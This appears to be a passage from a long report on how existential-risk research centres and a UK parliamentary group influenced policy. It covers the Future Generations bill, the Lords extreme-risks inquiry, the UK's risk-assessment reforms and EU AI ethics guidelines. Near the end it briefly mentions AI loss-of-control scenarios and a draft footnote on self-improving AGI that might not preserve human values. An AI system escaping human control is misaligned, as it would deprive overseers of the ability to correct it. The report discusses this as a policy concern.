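In March 2020, just before the Lords debated the bill, Charalambous claimed in *We must look to the long-term if we are to protect future generations' interests* that seventy MPs had expressed support for the campaign, including the prime minister and Jeremy Corbyn, the leader of the opposition. The government officially replied that month that it could not support the bill "as it stands", so a politician could evidently endorse the cause without accepting the duties the bill would impose.

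The secretariat took the reply as an invitation to negotiate and helped redraft the bill to appeal to Conservatives. In January 2021 it ran a "Wellbeing Week" with *The Big Issue*, in which young supporters met MPs for five minutes each. Sixty-six MPs from eight parties took part, but only 16 parliamentarians then signed a letter asking the prime minister to introduce the bill.

Bird introduced the new version in May 2021 as a private member's bill, meaning one from a parliamentarian who is not a minister. Such bills rarely become law, but his came first in the Lords ballot, which gave it priority, and only three peers spoke against it in the main debate. Simon Fell, a Conservative MP and vice-chair of the group, introduced a version in the Commons in June. The government remained unconvinced. When 17 parliamentarians wrote to the Attorney General about the rights of future generations, the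 reply raised concerns about the bill and suggested that existing arrangements were sufficient.

Bird's bill had reached committee stage in the Lords by October 2021, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended the following April, as unfinished private members' bills do. Brian and Hilton had already suggested spending less effort on the bill in that form and pursuing smaller changes in the same direction. In his 2025 retrospective, Hilton lists the campaign among the group's projects but not among its achievements.

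### The proposed Scottish commissioner

The Scottish campaign got further. It began largely by chance, when Philippa Whitford, a Scottish National Party (SNP) MP, showed an interest in Bird's bill after one of the group's events and wanted something similar for Scotland. The secretariat introduced her to Sophie Howe, then Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, and helped to draft a resolution, which the SNP conference passed by a large majority in November 2020. The secretariat then arranged a meeting between Whitford and charities such as Oxfam Scotland to build support for putting the policy in the party's manifesto.

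In its manifesto for the May 2021 election, the SNP, which governed Scotland, promised a law that would make every public body consider the long-term consequences of its decisions for people's wellbeing. The proposal's title changed from "Wellbeing of Current and Future Generations" to "Wellbeing and Sustainable Development", which Brian and Hilton attribute largely to the preferences of other charities. After the election two Greens joined the government, and one of them, Patrick Harvie, was specifically responsible for appointing a future generations commissioner.

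Progress then slowed. The Scottish Government held a public consultation on the proposed law in 2023. Respondents favoured a duty on public bodies to think about the long term but disagreed about whether Scotland needed a commissioner. The government also proposed adding the wellbeing of people "now and in the future" to the purpose of its National Performance Framework, the set of goals for public policy. This would encourage long-term thinking but not legally require it.

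Sarah Boyack, a Labour member of the Scottish Parliament, meanwhile introduced her own Wellbeing and Sustainable Development Bill. In December 2025 Hilton thought it unlikely to pass before the Scottish election due in 2026. Bills lapse if the Scottish Parliament has not passed them by the end of a session, so a member would then have to introduce it again in the new parliament. Scotland still had no commissioner more than four years after the manifesto promise.

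Even a commissioner might have done little about existential risk. Only one of the institutions that Jones and colleagues studied had explicitly considered global catastrophic or existential risks. Brian and Hilton expected commissioners to do good in the long run but conceded that the effect would depend on the details. Hilton has since moved further from reforming government in general, and now thinks work on specific risks to future generations might have achieved more.

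### How the group lapsed and returned

Brian and Hilton's report and Hilton's retrospective show how the staffing and the subject changed together.

| Period | Who ran the group | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 to March 2019 | Students and volunteers | Launch and early events |
| March 2019 to January 2021 | Hilton four days a week, Baylon one day, Brian full time from spring 2020 | Risk management, the inquiry, Bird's bill |
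| February 2021 to March 2022 | Brian full time, Hilton and Baylon one day a week each | The bill, and FutureCheck, a scheme for reviewing other bills |
| April to October 2022 | Baylon one day a week, Hilton half a day | Foresight |
| About November 2022 to January 2024 | Baylon full time | Defence, Ukraine, scenario planning |
| January 2024 to October 2025 | Nobody | None |

The group began to decline well before it closed. Hilton tried to raise money for more policy research, failed, and took another job in early 2021. FutureCheck, which asked citizens to examine proposed laws for their long-term effects, did not get past a pilot with the School of International Futures (SOIF). Brian resigned in March 2022, and by the end of that year Baylon was running the group alone.

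The work of the APPG for Future Generations followed Baylon's expertise. Its main publication of 2023 was a set of scenarios for Ukraine in 2040, which Baylon wrote with Ievgen Kylymnyk, formerly of the UN Development Programme. They spent six months on it and held more than ten workshops. The group said the Ukrainian Parliament planned to use the scenarios to test policies it was considering. This was long-term planning for a country at war, but it was not closely related to engineered pandemics or AI. Hilton later wrote that funders from the effective altruism movement may for a while have paid for work that did not match their interests, and that he could have warned them more clearly.

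The group's programme had always reflected the interests of whoever was running it, so the change of subject was less of a break than it might seem. Hilton says the earlier programme, on risk management and pandemics, matched his own interests as well as those of the members. For the group's first few years, the people running it happened to share the concerns of the existential-risk centres.

In early 2024 Baylon flew to the United States to care for her family, and the group's income was not steady enough for her to hire a replacement. Although it had once listed more than 100 parliamentarians, the group lost its registration in March, after less than three months without staff. Jones and colleagues had made longevity one of their tests and had seen governments close or weaken the Hungarian and Israeli institutions, but no government closed the APPG.

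Small groups like this often join and leave the register. Between 1 December 2025 and 12 January 2026, mySociety counted 21 removals and 12 additions. But this gap was long and spanned the July 2024 general election, after which every APPG had to register again. Giving What We Can, a charity that had collected donations for the secretariat, redirected the money to a different fund.

Baylon began rebuilding the group in mid-2025. It registered again that November with new officers, and in December it held a joint event with a cross-party foresight group in the Ukrainian Parliament. In March 2026, SOIF's *Why long term national strategy is mission critical for British democracy* mentioned an "intergenerational, cross-party group of MPs" that had begun asking how Parliament could act as guardian of the long term. This could have meant either the revived APPG or the Intergenerational Inquiry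 APPG, a separate body whose secretariat is at SOAS University of London. Hilton has left the Future Generations group entirely, and in his retrospective he asks anyone who might fund its work to contact Baylon.

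## Giving evidence to the House of Lords inquiry on extreme risks

The APPG for Future Generations never published its own inquiry, but it helped bring about one in the House of Lords. In October 2020 the Lords set up a Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, which Martin Rees, CSER's co-founder and one of the APPG's first officers, had called for. Rees sat on the committee, and his CSER colleagues gave evidence to it. The committee published its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, on 3 December 2021.

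### How the committee came about

In most years the Lords appoints a few special inquiry committees, which each study one subject for about a year and then disband. Any peer can suggest a subject. The Liaison Committee, which oversees the Lords' other committees, compares the suggestions and recommends a few to the House. It favours subjects that draw on peers' expertise, cut across government departments and fit into a year's work. Once the House agrees, another committee nominates members from the parties and the crossbenches. Parliament pays for the staff, so these committees don't need to do the fundraising that wore down the APPG. The risk committee's staff included clerks, a policy analyst and an operations officer. Its special adviser was David Alexander, a professor of disaster reduction at University College London.

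Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, credits the APPG with supporting Rees in his successful call for the committee. The charity was recommending the group to donors at the time, and it does not explain what the support was. A secretariat could have saved Rees time in drafting the case and finding allies. But he was a former president of the Royal Society, so his suggestion would have carried weight without help.

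The House appointed the committee on 15 October 2020, when Covid-19 had already shown much of the need for it. Before the pandemic, other countries had seen the UK's risk planning as a model, according to Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team that compiles the National Security Risk Assessment. But the 2017 National Risk Register had estimated that a new infectious disease could cause "up to 100" deaths. Piers Millett of FHI told the committee that senior policymakers had reacted with "incredulity" to the idea that an outbreak could still kill millions.

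The committee's members wrote that they never meant to hold a Covid inquiry. But the pandemic gave peers a strong reason to examine risk planning even without a request from the APPG, so the group probably had little influence on whether the committee was set up. Rees may have had more influence on its scope. Many other inquiries were already examining how the government had handled Covid, but this one also took evidence on AI, engineered germs, solar storms and failing infrastructure.

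### On both sides of the table

Three of the committee's 12 members declared a connection with CSER. Rees was involved in its research, while Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Lord Triesman were visiting researchers there. As members, they had access that no witness had. In June 2021 the committee received permission to read the "Official-Sensitive" version of the National Security Risk Assessment, the less secret of its two versions. It also spoke privately to two successive ministers about how to change the document.

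Four people from CSER and FHI gave oral evidence: Millett and Cassidy Nelson from FHI, and Simon Beard and Catherine Rhodes from CSER. The witness list places Rhodes at a biosecurity group at St Catharine's College, Cambridge, but CSER described her as its executive director. The written evidence included submissions from CSER, Toby Ord of FHI, Nelson and Gregory Lewis jointly, and Sam Hilton of the APPG.

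The centres' researchers had already given evidence to a Commons inquiry on robotics and AI in 2016 and to a Lords committee on AI in 2017–18. In its April 2018 report, the Lords committee cited *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a study published that February on how criminals and hostile states might misuse AI. Its lead authors were Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the AI committee, later joined the risk committee, and Avin led the team that wrote CSER's main submission to it.

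The committee heard from CSER's staff and cited them in its report, but a sceptic could argue that these citations show little about whether anyone outside the centre's own circle found the evidence persuasive. CSER's co-founder had called for an inquiry, with support from the parliamentary group that CSER had helped to start, and he and two of the centre's visiting researchers sat on the committee. CSER later publicised the citations.

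The volume of other evidence partly answers the concern about overlapping interests. The committee received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses over 29 sessions. The witnesses included insurers, retired generals, emergency planners, mountain rescuers, officials from Sweden and Singapore, and three novelists. The four from CSER and FHI made up less than 5 per cent of witnesses. Overlapping interests are also common in the Lords, which relies on members with outside expertise. Baroness McGregor-Smith was president of the British Chambers of Commerce, whose director-general gave evidence. Clement-Jones advised Airmic, an association of risk managers that sent in a submission. Alexander, the special adviser, was also a witness.

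The centres' witnesses were unevenly distributed across the sessions, however. Four of the seven witnesses on biosecurity and AI, the two technologies that most concerned the centres, came from FHI or from Cambridge centres working on these risks. Nelson and Rhodes were two of the three witnesses on biosecurity. Beard and Stephen Cave, who ran another Cambridge centre that studies AI, were two of the four on AI. The committee also heard Millett in its second session and Beard in its fourth, when its members were still learning the subject. The centres had little presence in the evidence on floods, insurance and local emergency planning.

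Rees's suggestion had influenced the choice of subject before anyone gave evidence, so the large number of witnesses had no effect on that choice. The nine members with no declared tie to CSER, including the chair, could not undo it, but they did reject the centre's ideas on several points.

### What the committee recommended

The committee concentrated on the National Security Risk Assessment. The 2019 edition covered about 130 risks. For each one, a department wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which it judged to lie between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. Each scenario had a score from one to five for its likelihood in the next two years and another for its impact, and each extra point stood for a tenfold increase. Officials then plotted the two scores on a grid.

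A two-year window makes rare disasters look negligible. If a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, its chance is about 2 per cent over two years but about 14 per cent over 15 years. Hargreaves defended the short window because longer forecasts are less certain. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Lengthening the window would not reorder the list much, since it raises the figure for every rare but steady risk by about the same factor. A longer window matters more for risks that are growing, such as those from new technologies.

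The grid had other weaknesses. John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, objected that officials averaged a risk's impact scores across very different kinds of harm, such as deaths, economic damage and effects on foreign relations. An event that scored very highly on one of these could therefore score only moderately overall. The likelihood estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more for malicious attacks and other risks with no statistical record. The committee concluded that the grid could give officials false confidence.

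Its main recommendations were:

- an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, under a Government Chief Risk Officer, to set standards and audit departments' preparations
- a new National Security Risk and Resilience Assessment that looks five years ahead, with annual updates and a 15-year assessment for unlikely, slow-building and especially serious risks
- several scenarios for any risk that could unfold in different ways, and a second grid showing how vulnerable the country is to each risk
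- publication of the Official-Sensitive assessment, except where this would directly threaten national security
- the return of a ministerial subcommittee on threats and hazards, which the government had suspended in July 2019
- a spending target for resilience
- a renewed Biological Security Strategy, with a plan for carrying it out
- a yearly debate on the risk assessment in both Houses, and a new joint select committee to scrutinise risk planning

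The committee preferred an independent office to a new minister largely because of evidence from Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister. Letwin argued that a resilience minister would be too junior to make the chancellor or prime minister spend money on something that was not happening. An independent office could embarrass departments but had no money to give them, so the committee paired it with the spending target. It wanted the government to base that target on the office's view of what the country needed. The committee also criticised the Treasury's method of valuing projects, which gives less weight to benefits the further they lie in the future and so counts against preparing for a disaster that may be decades away.

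FHI's evidence most closely matched the recommendation on biological security. The government's 2018 strategy had 48 pages, one of which dealt with implementation. Millett said that carrying out the existing strategy "would go a long way to addressing the current gaps", and the committee quoted him just before calling for the strategy to be renewed. But Opi Outhwaite, a legal academic, also gave evidence on the strategy, saying that the government had implemented "very little" of it before Covid, and a joint committee of both Houses had already criticised the lack of leadership on biological security.

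The government replied in March 2022. Lord Mair, who had sat on the committee, said the reply accepted most of the recommendations "at least in principle", according to CSIC, the Cambridge infrastructure research centre where he was founding head.

### How much came from CSER's evidence

Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, used "extreme risks" to mean only global catastrophic and existential risks. They asked the committee to ensure that any government risk assessment could handle both. The committee chose a much wider definition, covering events at "global, national or regional levels" that could cause serious loss of life or value, or harm society in other ways. It did not mention extinction. This definition left room for case studies of a damaged reservoir in Derbyshire and the Icelandic ash cloud that grounded flights in 2010, both far smaller than the disasters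 CSER exists to study.

The table follows four of CSER's proposals into the report.

| CSER's proposal | What the committee did | Other witnesses with similar views |
|---|---|---|
| "regular, transparent and formal foresight" | Adopted. It told the government to "make more use of systems thinking and Futures techniques". | Millett |
| "a systems-based approach to resilience" in place of a focus on single hazards | Adapted. It wanted a risk assessment "oriented around common consequences", but used another expert's way of classifying risks. | Letwin, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the business group Resilience First |
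| "pursuing international agreements and action" | Adapted. It asked the government to say which agreements it wanted, and called for global disease surveillance. | Nelson, Vallance |
| "arms control agreements on military AI applications" | Absent from its recommendations on international work. | Cave and two others backed international work on AI risks in general |

CSER's influence is easiest to trace on foresight, the use of systematic methods to think about possible futures. The committee wrote that many witnesses had praised these methods, citing Beard, CSER's written evidence and Millett in a footnote. It also reported Beard's warning against "hype" and his advice that such work should be open to challenge and involve a diverse group of people. These requests were as modest as those Beckstead and Ord had made in 2014.

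The committee had a choice between two schemes for classifying extreme risks. Avin and colleagues proposed analysing each risk in three parts: the vital system it damages, the way the damage spreads round the world, and the failure to prevent or contain it. In a pandemic, for example, a germ attacks the human body, travel carries it between countries, and governments fail to stop it in time. The German risk scholar Ortwin Renn sorts risks into six classes by how governments should manage them, and names the classes after figures from Greek myth. His "Cassandra" class contains likely and serious dangers, such as climate change, that people ignore because the harm arrives so late.

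The committee recommended Renn's risk classes, although it accepted that their names might need to change. The classes linked each type of risk to a way of managing it, and Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland already used versions of them. CSER's scheme was better suited to working out how a local shock could become a worldwide catastrophe, which was not the committee's main concern. The committee shared CSER's interest in cascading failures, but so did many other witnesses. Jim Hall, an Oxford professor of climate and environmental risks, told the committee that in his tests, 40 per cent of failures in the electricity system also brought down other infrastructure that depended on it.

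CSER's other major theme, global justice, had less influence. Avin and colleagues devoted a large part of their submission to it, arguing that inequality makes catastrophes more likely and that governments must decide fairly who pays to prevent them. The committee's recommendations on risk assessment and international work do not address these arguments. They deal mainly with how the UK should run its own planning, which the House had asked the committee to examine.

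When the report came out, CSER drew attention to two other recommendations, the Chief Risk Officer and the longer timeframe for the risk assessment, and noted that both had featured in recent reports by CSER, FHI and other UK researchers. Neither is in the evidence that Avin and colleagues submitted, but the centres' ideas could have reached the committee by other routes. For example, Hilton and Baylon had criticised short time horizons in a February 2021 paper, and Rees could raise any of these ideas in the committee's discussions.

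The longer timeframe is hard to attribute to the centres, because several other witnesses also asked for it, including Vallance, the disaster researcher Carina Fearnley and Lord Harris, who chaired the National Preparedness Commission. The centres more plausibly influenced the recommendation for a Chief Risk Officer. In the discussion before that recommendation, the committee does not credit the job title to any witness, so it may have come from the centres' reports. But the committee's argument for an independent body drew on Letwin, Spiegelhalter, the nuclear industry's Tim Stone and Brian Collins of the National Preparedness Commission.

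## What the UK government changed in its planning for extreme risks

Between 2021 and 2026 the UK government extended the period covered by its main risk assessment, opened the assessment to more outside scrutiny and published a new strategy against biological threats. It did not appoint a chief risk officer with authority over departments or set a spending target for resilience. Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine gave ministers their own reasons to act during the same years.

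### How the National Security Risk Assessment works

The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register*, the public version of the assessment, covers risks that would have a substantial effect on the country's safety, security or critical systems. For each risk, a department scores the reasonable worst-case scenario from one to five for impact and from one to five for likelihood over a fixed number of years.

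Officials look across the impacts of all these scenarios to draw up planning assumptions, which set a benchmark for capabilities that would help in many different emergencies. If a scenario understates a disaster, the benchmark will probably be too low.

This method's scoring can rank a rare but vast catastrophe below a smaller, more likely one. Suppose that any event with more than 1,000 deaths gets the top impact score of five. Suppose also that, over the next two years, there is a 10 per cent chance of an industrial accident that would kill 2,000 people and a 0.2 per cent chance of an engineered pandemic that would kill 20 million people in the UK. Both score five for impact, but the accident scores higher for likelihood, so it looks like the greater risk. Yet multiplying deaths by probability gives an expected toll of 200 for the accident and 40,000 for the pandemic.

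A five-year window would not change the order of the two risks, because it would make both more likely. An impact scale with no upper limit would help more, as would the separate list of "very high-consequence risks" that the Lords committee proposed.

A department can also leave out the worst scenario before anyone scores it. If it finds 20 million deaths implausible, it will write a milder scenario instead. Before Covid-19, officials had ranked a pandemic among the highest-priority risks, but they expected influenza. The coronavirus had killed some 211,000 people in the UK by January 2023, compared with an estimate of up to 100, according to the opening speech in a Lords debate reported by Hansard (2023).

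### What the centres asked for

The government had begun to reconsider how it assessed risks before the centres published their fullest proposals. In March 2021 it published the Integrated Review, which set its security, defence and foreign policy for the next decade. In it, the government promised a national resilience strategy and highlighted "low-probability, catastrophic-impact threats". An external review of the risk assessment was also under way.

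That June, Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021), in *Future Proof*, set out what they thought the government should do next. Sam Hilton, who had run the APPG for Future Generations, contributed the section on risk management. He proposed "three lines of defence", a structure that banks and other companies use:

- Departments would manage their own risks day to day, with new units of two to six civil servants for extreme ones.
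- A Chief Risk Officer would run a central office, with power to assign a risk to a minister and hold that minister to account for it.
- A National Extreme Risks Institute, independent of the government and accountable to Parliament, would audit the work of both.

Hilton argued that urgent business pushes rare risks aside unless it is somebody's job to deal with them. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat in the Cabinet Office was good at identifying risks, but he found nobody checking whether departments' plans would work. He acknowledged that a new structure might become isolated from the rest of government, and suggested an oversight committee to prevent this. A cheaper option was to have the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, audit the plans, although it would lack expertise in extreme risks.

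Ord and colleagues costed many of their proposals. The new risk structure would cost £8.3 million a year, and a single body responsible for all biological threats would cost £1 million. The costed annual items came to about £53 million, including £35 million for computing power for AI safety research and socially useful AI. This was far less than the £300 billion they gave as the cost of Covid-19 in 2020, but it excluded several uncosted requests, including more money for biosecurity research.

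Ord and colleagues also wanted the Treasury to change how it values the future. The Treasury's standard discount rate is 3.5 per cent a year, so it values a benefit of £1 billion in 30 years' time at about £356 million today. Part of that rate reflects a simple preference for having things sooner, and they wanted that part set at zero. They added that the formula behind the rate does not work for disasters large enough to shrink the economy, because it assumes that people in the future will be richer.

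CSER made a separate submission in September 2021, when the Cabinet Office asked for evidence on the resilience strategy. In *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) praised the government for already treating catastrophic and existential risks as a category needing its own planning. They asked it to name those risks in the strategy's opening vision and to explain how the strategy would continue after 2030.

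FHI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and CLTR then made the same case jointly in *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*. The paper is undated, but it calls the Integrated Review "last year's", which places it in 2022. The three centres wanted the risk assessment to look "well beyond two years" and repeated the call for three lines of defence. They gave less detail this time, asking for a "Chief Risk Officer-type role" and noting that Whitehall was already exploring the model.

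Ministers were paying attention by then. Penny Mordaunt, a Cabinet Office minister, had said in July 2021 that the government needed to follow the work of "the Oxford Institute on the Future of Humanity". Boris Johnson, the prime minister, quoted Ord in a speech to the United Nations that September. Four of the seven public figures who endorsed *Future Proof* also sat on the Lords committee or gave evidence to it, so the centres' proposals and the committee's shared some supporters.

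### How the government responded

The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) was the formal reply to the Lords committee's 30 recommendations. The government accepted nine, agreed with "the principle" of 18, rejected two, on the duties of infrastructure operators and pay for volunteers, and left one for a later review. Agreeing in principle often meant that officials thought existing work already met the recommendation.

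The table follows the centres' main demands from that reply to July 2026. The committee had made several of the same demands.

| Demand | Reply in 2022 | Position by July 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A longer time horizon | Up to five years for some risks, two for malicious ones | Two to five years, with a separate analysis of chronic risks | Partly done |
| Outside experts to check the risk assessment | Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the method | Expert panels with independent chairs review the risks | Done |
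| Independent audit of preparations | Agreed in principle | Pilot completed, full programme still to start | Partly done |
| A chief risk officer with powers | Deferred | No such post | Not done |
| A spending rule for resilience | Agreed to explore investment | Individual grants but no target | Not done |
| Engineered pandemics in the register | Promised a new biological strategy | Strategy published in 2023; an unknown disease features in the guide to the register | Partly done |
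| AI in the register | No commitment | Listed as a chronic risk | Partly done |

### A longer view, with exceptions

The government's *Resilience Framework* of December 2022 confirmed that officials had updated the assessment that year with a new method. It promised a longer timescale, several scenarios and more external challenge.

But the longer timescale did not cover malicious risks such as an attack with an engineered germ, which was one of the centres' greatest worries. In the March reply, the Cabinet Office had argued that uncertainty about malicious risks became "unacceptably high beyond 2 years". The objection has some force, because officials cannot forecast what a particular terrorist group will want to do in ten years. They could still estimate how many people will have the skills and equipment to make a dangerous germ by then, and *Future Proof* expressed concern about that trend.

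The Lords committee had also asked for a 15-year assessment of unlikely and especially serious risks, but the government did not respond directly to that request. When Lord Clement-Jones, who had sat on the committee, raised it in January 2023, the minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, conceded that "the main focus is on the next five years", as recorded in Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023).

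The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), published in July, was its first dedicated assessment of medium- and long-term risks. It covers 26 risks in seven themes, including technology and biosecurity. The government defines chronic risks as threats that "gradually undermine our economy, security, and way of life". An unlikely disaster that could strike suddenly in 2035 does not fit this definition, and it is also beyond the five years that the main assessment covers.

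### Scrutiny without a chief risk officer

Outside scrutiny improved more. The Royal Academy of Engineering carried out what the government called a "semi-independent" review of the method, the first time an external organisation had contributed so much to one. By 2026, independently chaired panels of scientific and technical experts were reviewing individual risks. The public also got more information. In the foreword to the 2023 *National Risk Register*, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, wrote that officials had left out details only for specific reasons such as national security.

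Scrutiny of the country's actual preparations started later. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on the 2025 plan, describes two new checks. Officials set up a red team to look for weaknesses, and it questioned the government's assessment of its own 23 emergency capabilities. In December 2025, the Cabinet Office also piloted independent panels that will examine plans for the worst crises. Both checks resemble proposals in *Future Proof*, but the Cabinet Office runs the panels itself, whereas the institute proposed in *Future Proof* would have answered to Parliament.

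The government was much more reluctant to create a chief risk officer. In 2022 it promised to consider the idea after two other inquiries had finished. It warned that a new post might weaken the accountability of "those most responsible for managing risk", meaning departments. The research centres thought instead that a department would take an unlikely disaster seriously only if somebody at the centre of government could demand to see its plans. Their proposal partly answers the government's concern because it kept ministers responsible for their own departments' risks, but a department might still do only what was needed to satisfy the chief risk officer.

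The government chose posts and committees with less authority. The *Resilience Framework* created a Head of Resilience to "guide best practice, encourage adherence to standards, and set guidance". This official could advise departments, but the description includes no power to assign risks to ministers. Later the prime minister set up a Cabinet committee on resilience, according to the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025). In 2026 the government was recruiting the last of five "Chief Resilience Officers", but these officers lead emergency planning in local areas and have no authority over Whitehall. Each department remains responsible for the risks in its field.

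The Cabinet Office also reversed part of its reorganisation. By January 2023 it had created a directorate for long-term resilience alongside a separate unit for crises, as Neville-Rolfe explained in the Lords debate. In 2025 it merged the two into the COBR Directorate, named after the government's emergency committee. The merger may help planners learn from real emergencies, but it also puts long-term work in the same organisation as the crisis work that, in the centres' view, tends to displace it.

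The government made no visible progress on spending rules. It never created the independent office meant to guide the Lords committee's proposed spending target. Its 2022 reply supported "investing in resilience" but did not mention the discount rate. The Cabinet Office progress report lists sums for particular schemes, such as £3.5 million in 2026/27 for the five areas with local resilience officers, but no overall target.

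### Pandemics and AI

Officials did most of what the centres wanted on biological security. The government had promised to renew its strategy in 2022 and published it in 2023, aiming to make the UK resilient to "a spectrum of biological risks" by 2030. It reports on progress every year, so outsiders can track it, as the Lords committee wanted. In its own assessment in July 2026, the government claimed progress on all 15 of the strategy's outcomes and said it would meet its medium-term commitments by 2028.

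The government also rehearsed for a pandemic in Exercise Pegasus, which the Cabinet Office calls the largest such rehearsal in UK history. Central departments, the devolved governments and local emergency planners took part over three main days. The early findings fed into a Pandemic Preparedness Strategy in March 2026, but officials do not expect to publish the full report until that winter. In 2017, GPP had recommended exercises of this type, but wanted several countries to rehearse together for an engineered pathogen.

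Officials have also stopped assuming that the next pandemic will be influenza, and now plan for diseases that spread by any of five routes. The 2026 register treats a pandemic as one of the two most severe risks to the country, with a high likelihood and a potentially catastrophic impact, according to *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from the BCI, a professional body for people who plan for disruption. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) highlights "disease X", a common label for a disease that nobody has yet identified. An engineered germ would fit that label, but it could spread faster or kill more people than a natural one, so plans for "disease X" will cover it only if the worst-case scenario is severe enough.

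In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition of the National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic (slower-moving) risk (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reported that the government added several cyber-attacks and a large IT failure to the register that July. When the Cabinet Office described the risks from AI that month, it mentioned the economy, jobs, social trust and deepfakes.

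Classing AI as a chronic risk suits problems that may build up over years, such as job losses, much better than it suits a sudden loss of control over AI. Planning assumptions come from the worst-case scenarios that departments write for acute risks, so emergency planners may have no benchmark for such an event. The government took up loss of control elsewhere, through the AI safety institutions it created from 2023.

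### How far the changes went

Sam Hilton reviewed these changes in December 2025 and called them "incremental, although not transformative". He added that officials do much of this work out of public view and may have achieved more than outsiders can see. Hilton wrote many of the proposals, so he had a reason to exaggerate their success, which makes his modest verdict more believable. He might also have undervalued the changes if they fell short of what he had asked for.

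The Cabinet Office was more positive in July 2026, writing that the government had "majorly transformed" how it assesses the country's resilience since the pandemic. The red team, the expert panels and the chronic risks analysis support that claim to some extent, since none of them existed in this form when the Lords committee reported.

Slow progress on one central promise supports Hilton. In March 2022 officials agreed to use several scenarios for a risk where this would reduce uncertainty, and that December the government said it had updated the assessment with the new method. But in July 2026 the Cabinet Office still described a single reasonable worst case for each risk. It was reviewing the method again, partly to "consider multiple risk-scenarios", with changes to follow from 2027. On the published evidence, the government was reconsidering something it had agreed to four years earlier,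 though the secret version of the assessment may already contain more scenarios.

The government set up the UK Resilience Forum in 2021 to bring together emergency planners, businesses and charities, and cited it repeatedly in the 2022 reply. The 2026 report announces that a forum with the same name will hold its "inaugural meeting" that autumn.

Hilton's judgement therefore fits the risk assessment and the division of responsibility in Whitehall. It may be too harsh on biological security, where the government has a funded programme and has rehearsed for a pandemic. Even there, most of the published results are strategies, exercises and assessments, which can reveal gaps. Closing those gaps will take money and someone with the authority to make departments act.

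### Covid, the inquiries and the war

In the 2022 reply, the Cabinet Office said that officials had identified many of the committee's improvements "separately", through internal reviews and a National Audit Office report on preparations for Covid-19. A government has an obvious reason to say that it was already acting. But the Integrated Review had promised to renew the biological strategy before either *Future Proof* or the Lords report appeared, so neither can have prompted that promise.

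Other organisations had also taken up some of the centres' ideas. The Government Actuary's Department's *Should the UK have a Chief Risk Officer?* (2022) noted "several calls recently" for the post. The government did not adopt the proposals most closely associated with the centres, which were for an officer with power over ministers and an institute devoted to extreme risks. Former officials and government scientists, as well as the centres, supported the changes it did make, such as a longer time horizon and more outside challenge.

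Later reforms owe more to public inquiries. Pat McFadden, the minister responsible, told the Commons that the Resilience Action Plan resulted from a review of resilience he ordered in July 2024 (McFadden, 2025). ADS, the defence industry's trade association, describes that review as a response to the first report of the Covid-19 Inquiry and to the inquiry into the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire. The Grenfell inquiry led directly to one of the new checks, in which local emergency planners review one another's work.

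War also changed the government's priorities. McFadden's foreword to the plan (UK Government, 2025) begins with the pandemic and the war in Europe, then turns to tariffs and cyber gangs. The government has since started a Home Defence Programme to prepare the country for conflict. It is updating the "War Books", which set out what each department would do if the UK came under attack, and plans a national exercise in 2027 involving everyone from local emergency services to ministers.

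## Expert groups and lobbying in the European Union

Existential-risk researchers tried to influence EU policy on AI in two ways. From 2018, people from CSER took part in or advised an expert group appointed by the European Commission. From 2021, FLI lobbied the EU's institutions directly over the AI Act. The Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, amend and adopt them. In 2019 the expert group moved its mention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a human can, into a footnote. In 2025 an official EU code listed loss of human control over AI as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess.

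### The High-Level Expert Group on AI

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 and asked it for ethics guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment. Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, reports in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that it had 52 members from 28 countries. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was a member and later also advised the UN.

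Business had the most seats. Loi, Gießler and colleagues, in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, counted 24 business representatives, 17 academics, five people from civil society and six others. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, included lobbying associations and counted 26 industry members, half the group. They found only four experts in ethics.

The group had six months to write a draft and three more to revise it. Its rules called for consensus, with a vote only if that failed. Any member could publish a dissent instead of signing, but nobody did. Such rules make it easier to block a controversial passage than to insert one, which put anyone who wanted to discuss AGI at a disadvantage.

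FLI had a small, indirect influence on the draft. The group took its five ethical principles from AI4People, an academic project that had condensed them from several earlier sets, including FLI's Asilomar AI Principles of 2017. The Asilomar principles include warnings about highly capable AI, but the five were general ones such as "do good" and "be fair".

### How AGI became a footnote

AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, published on 18 December 2018, had a section on "potential longer-term concerns". Its three examples were artificial consciousness, machines that make and act on their own moral judgements, and "Unsupervised Recursively Self-Improving Artificial General Intelligence". According to a footnote, an AGI might design a more powerful successor, which would then design another, and nothing would guarantee that human values survived each redesign, even if the original designers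 had carefully built them in.

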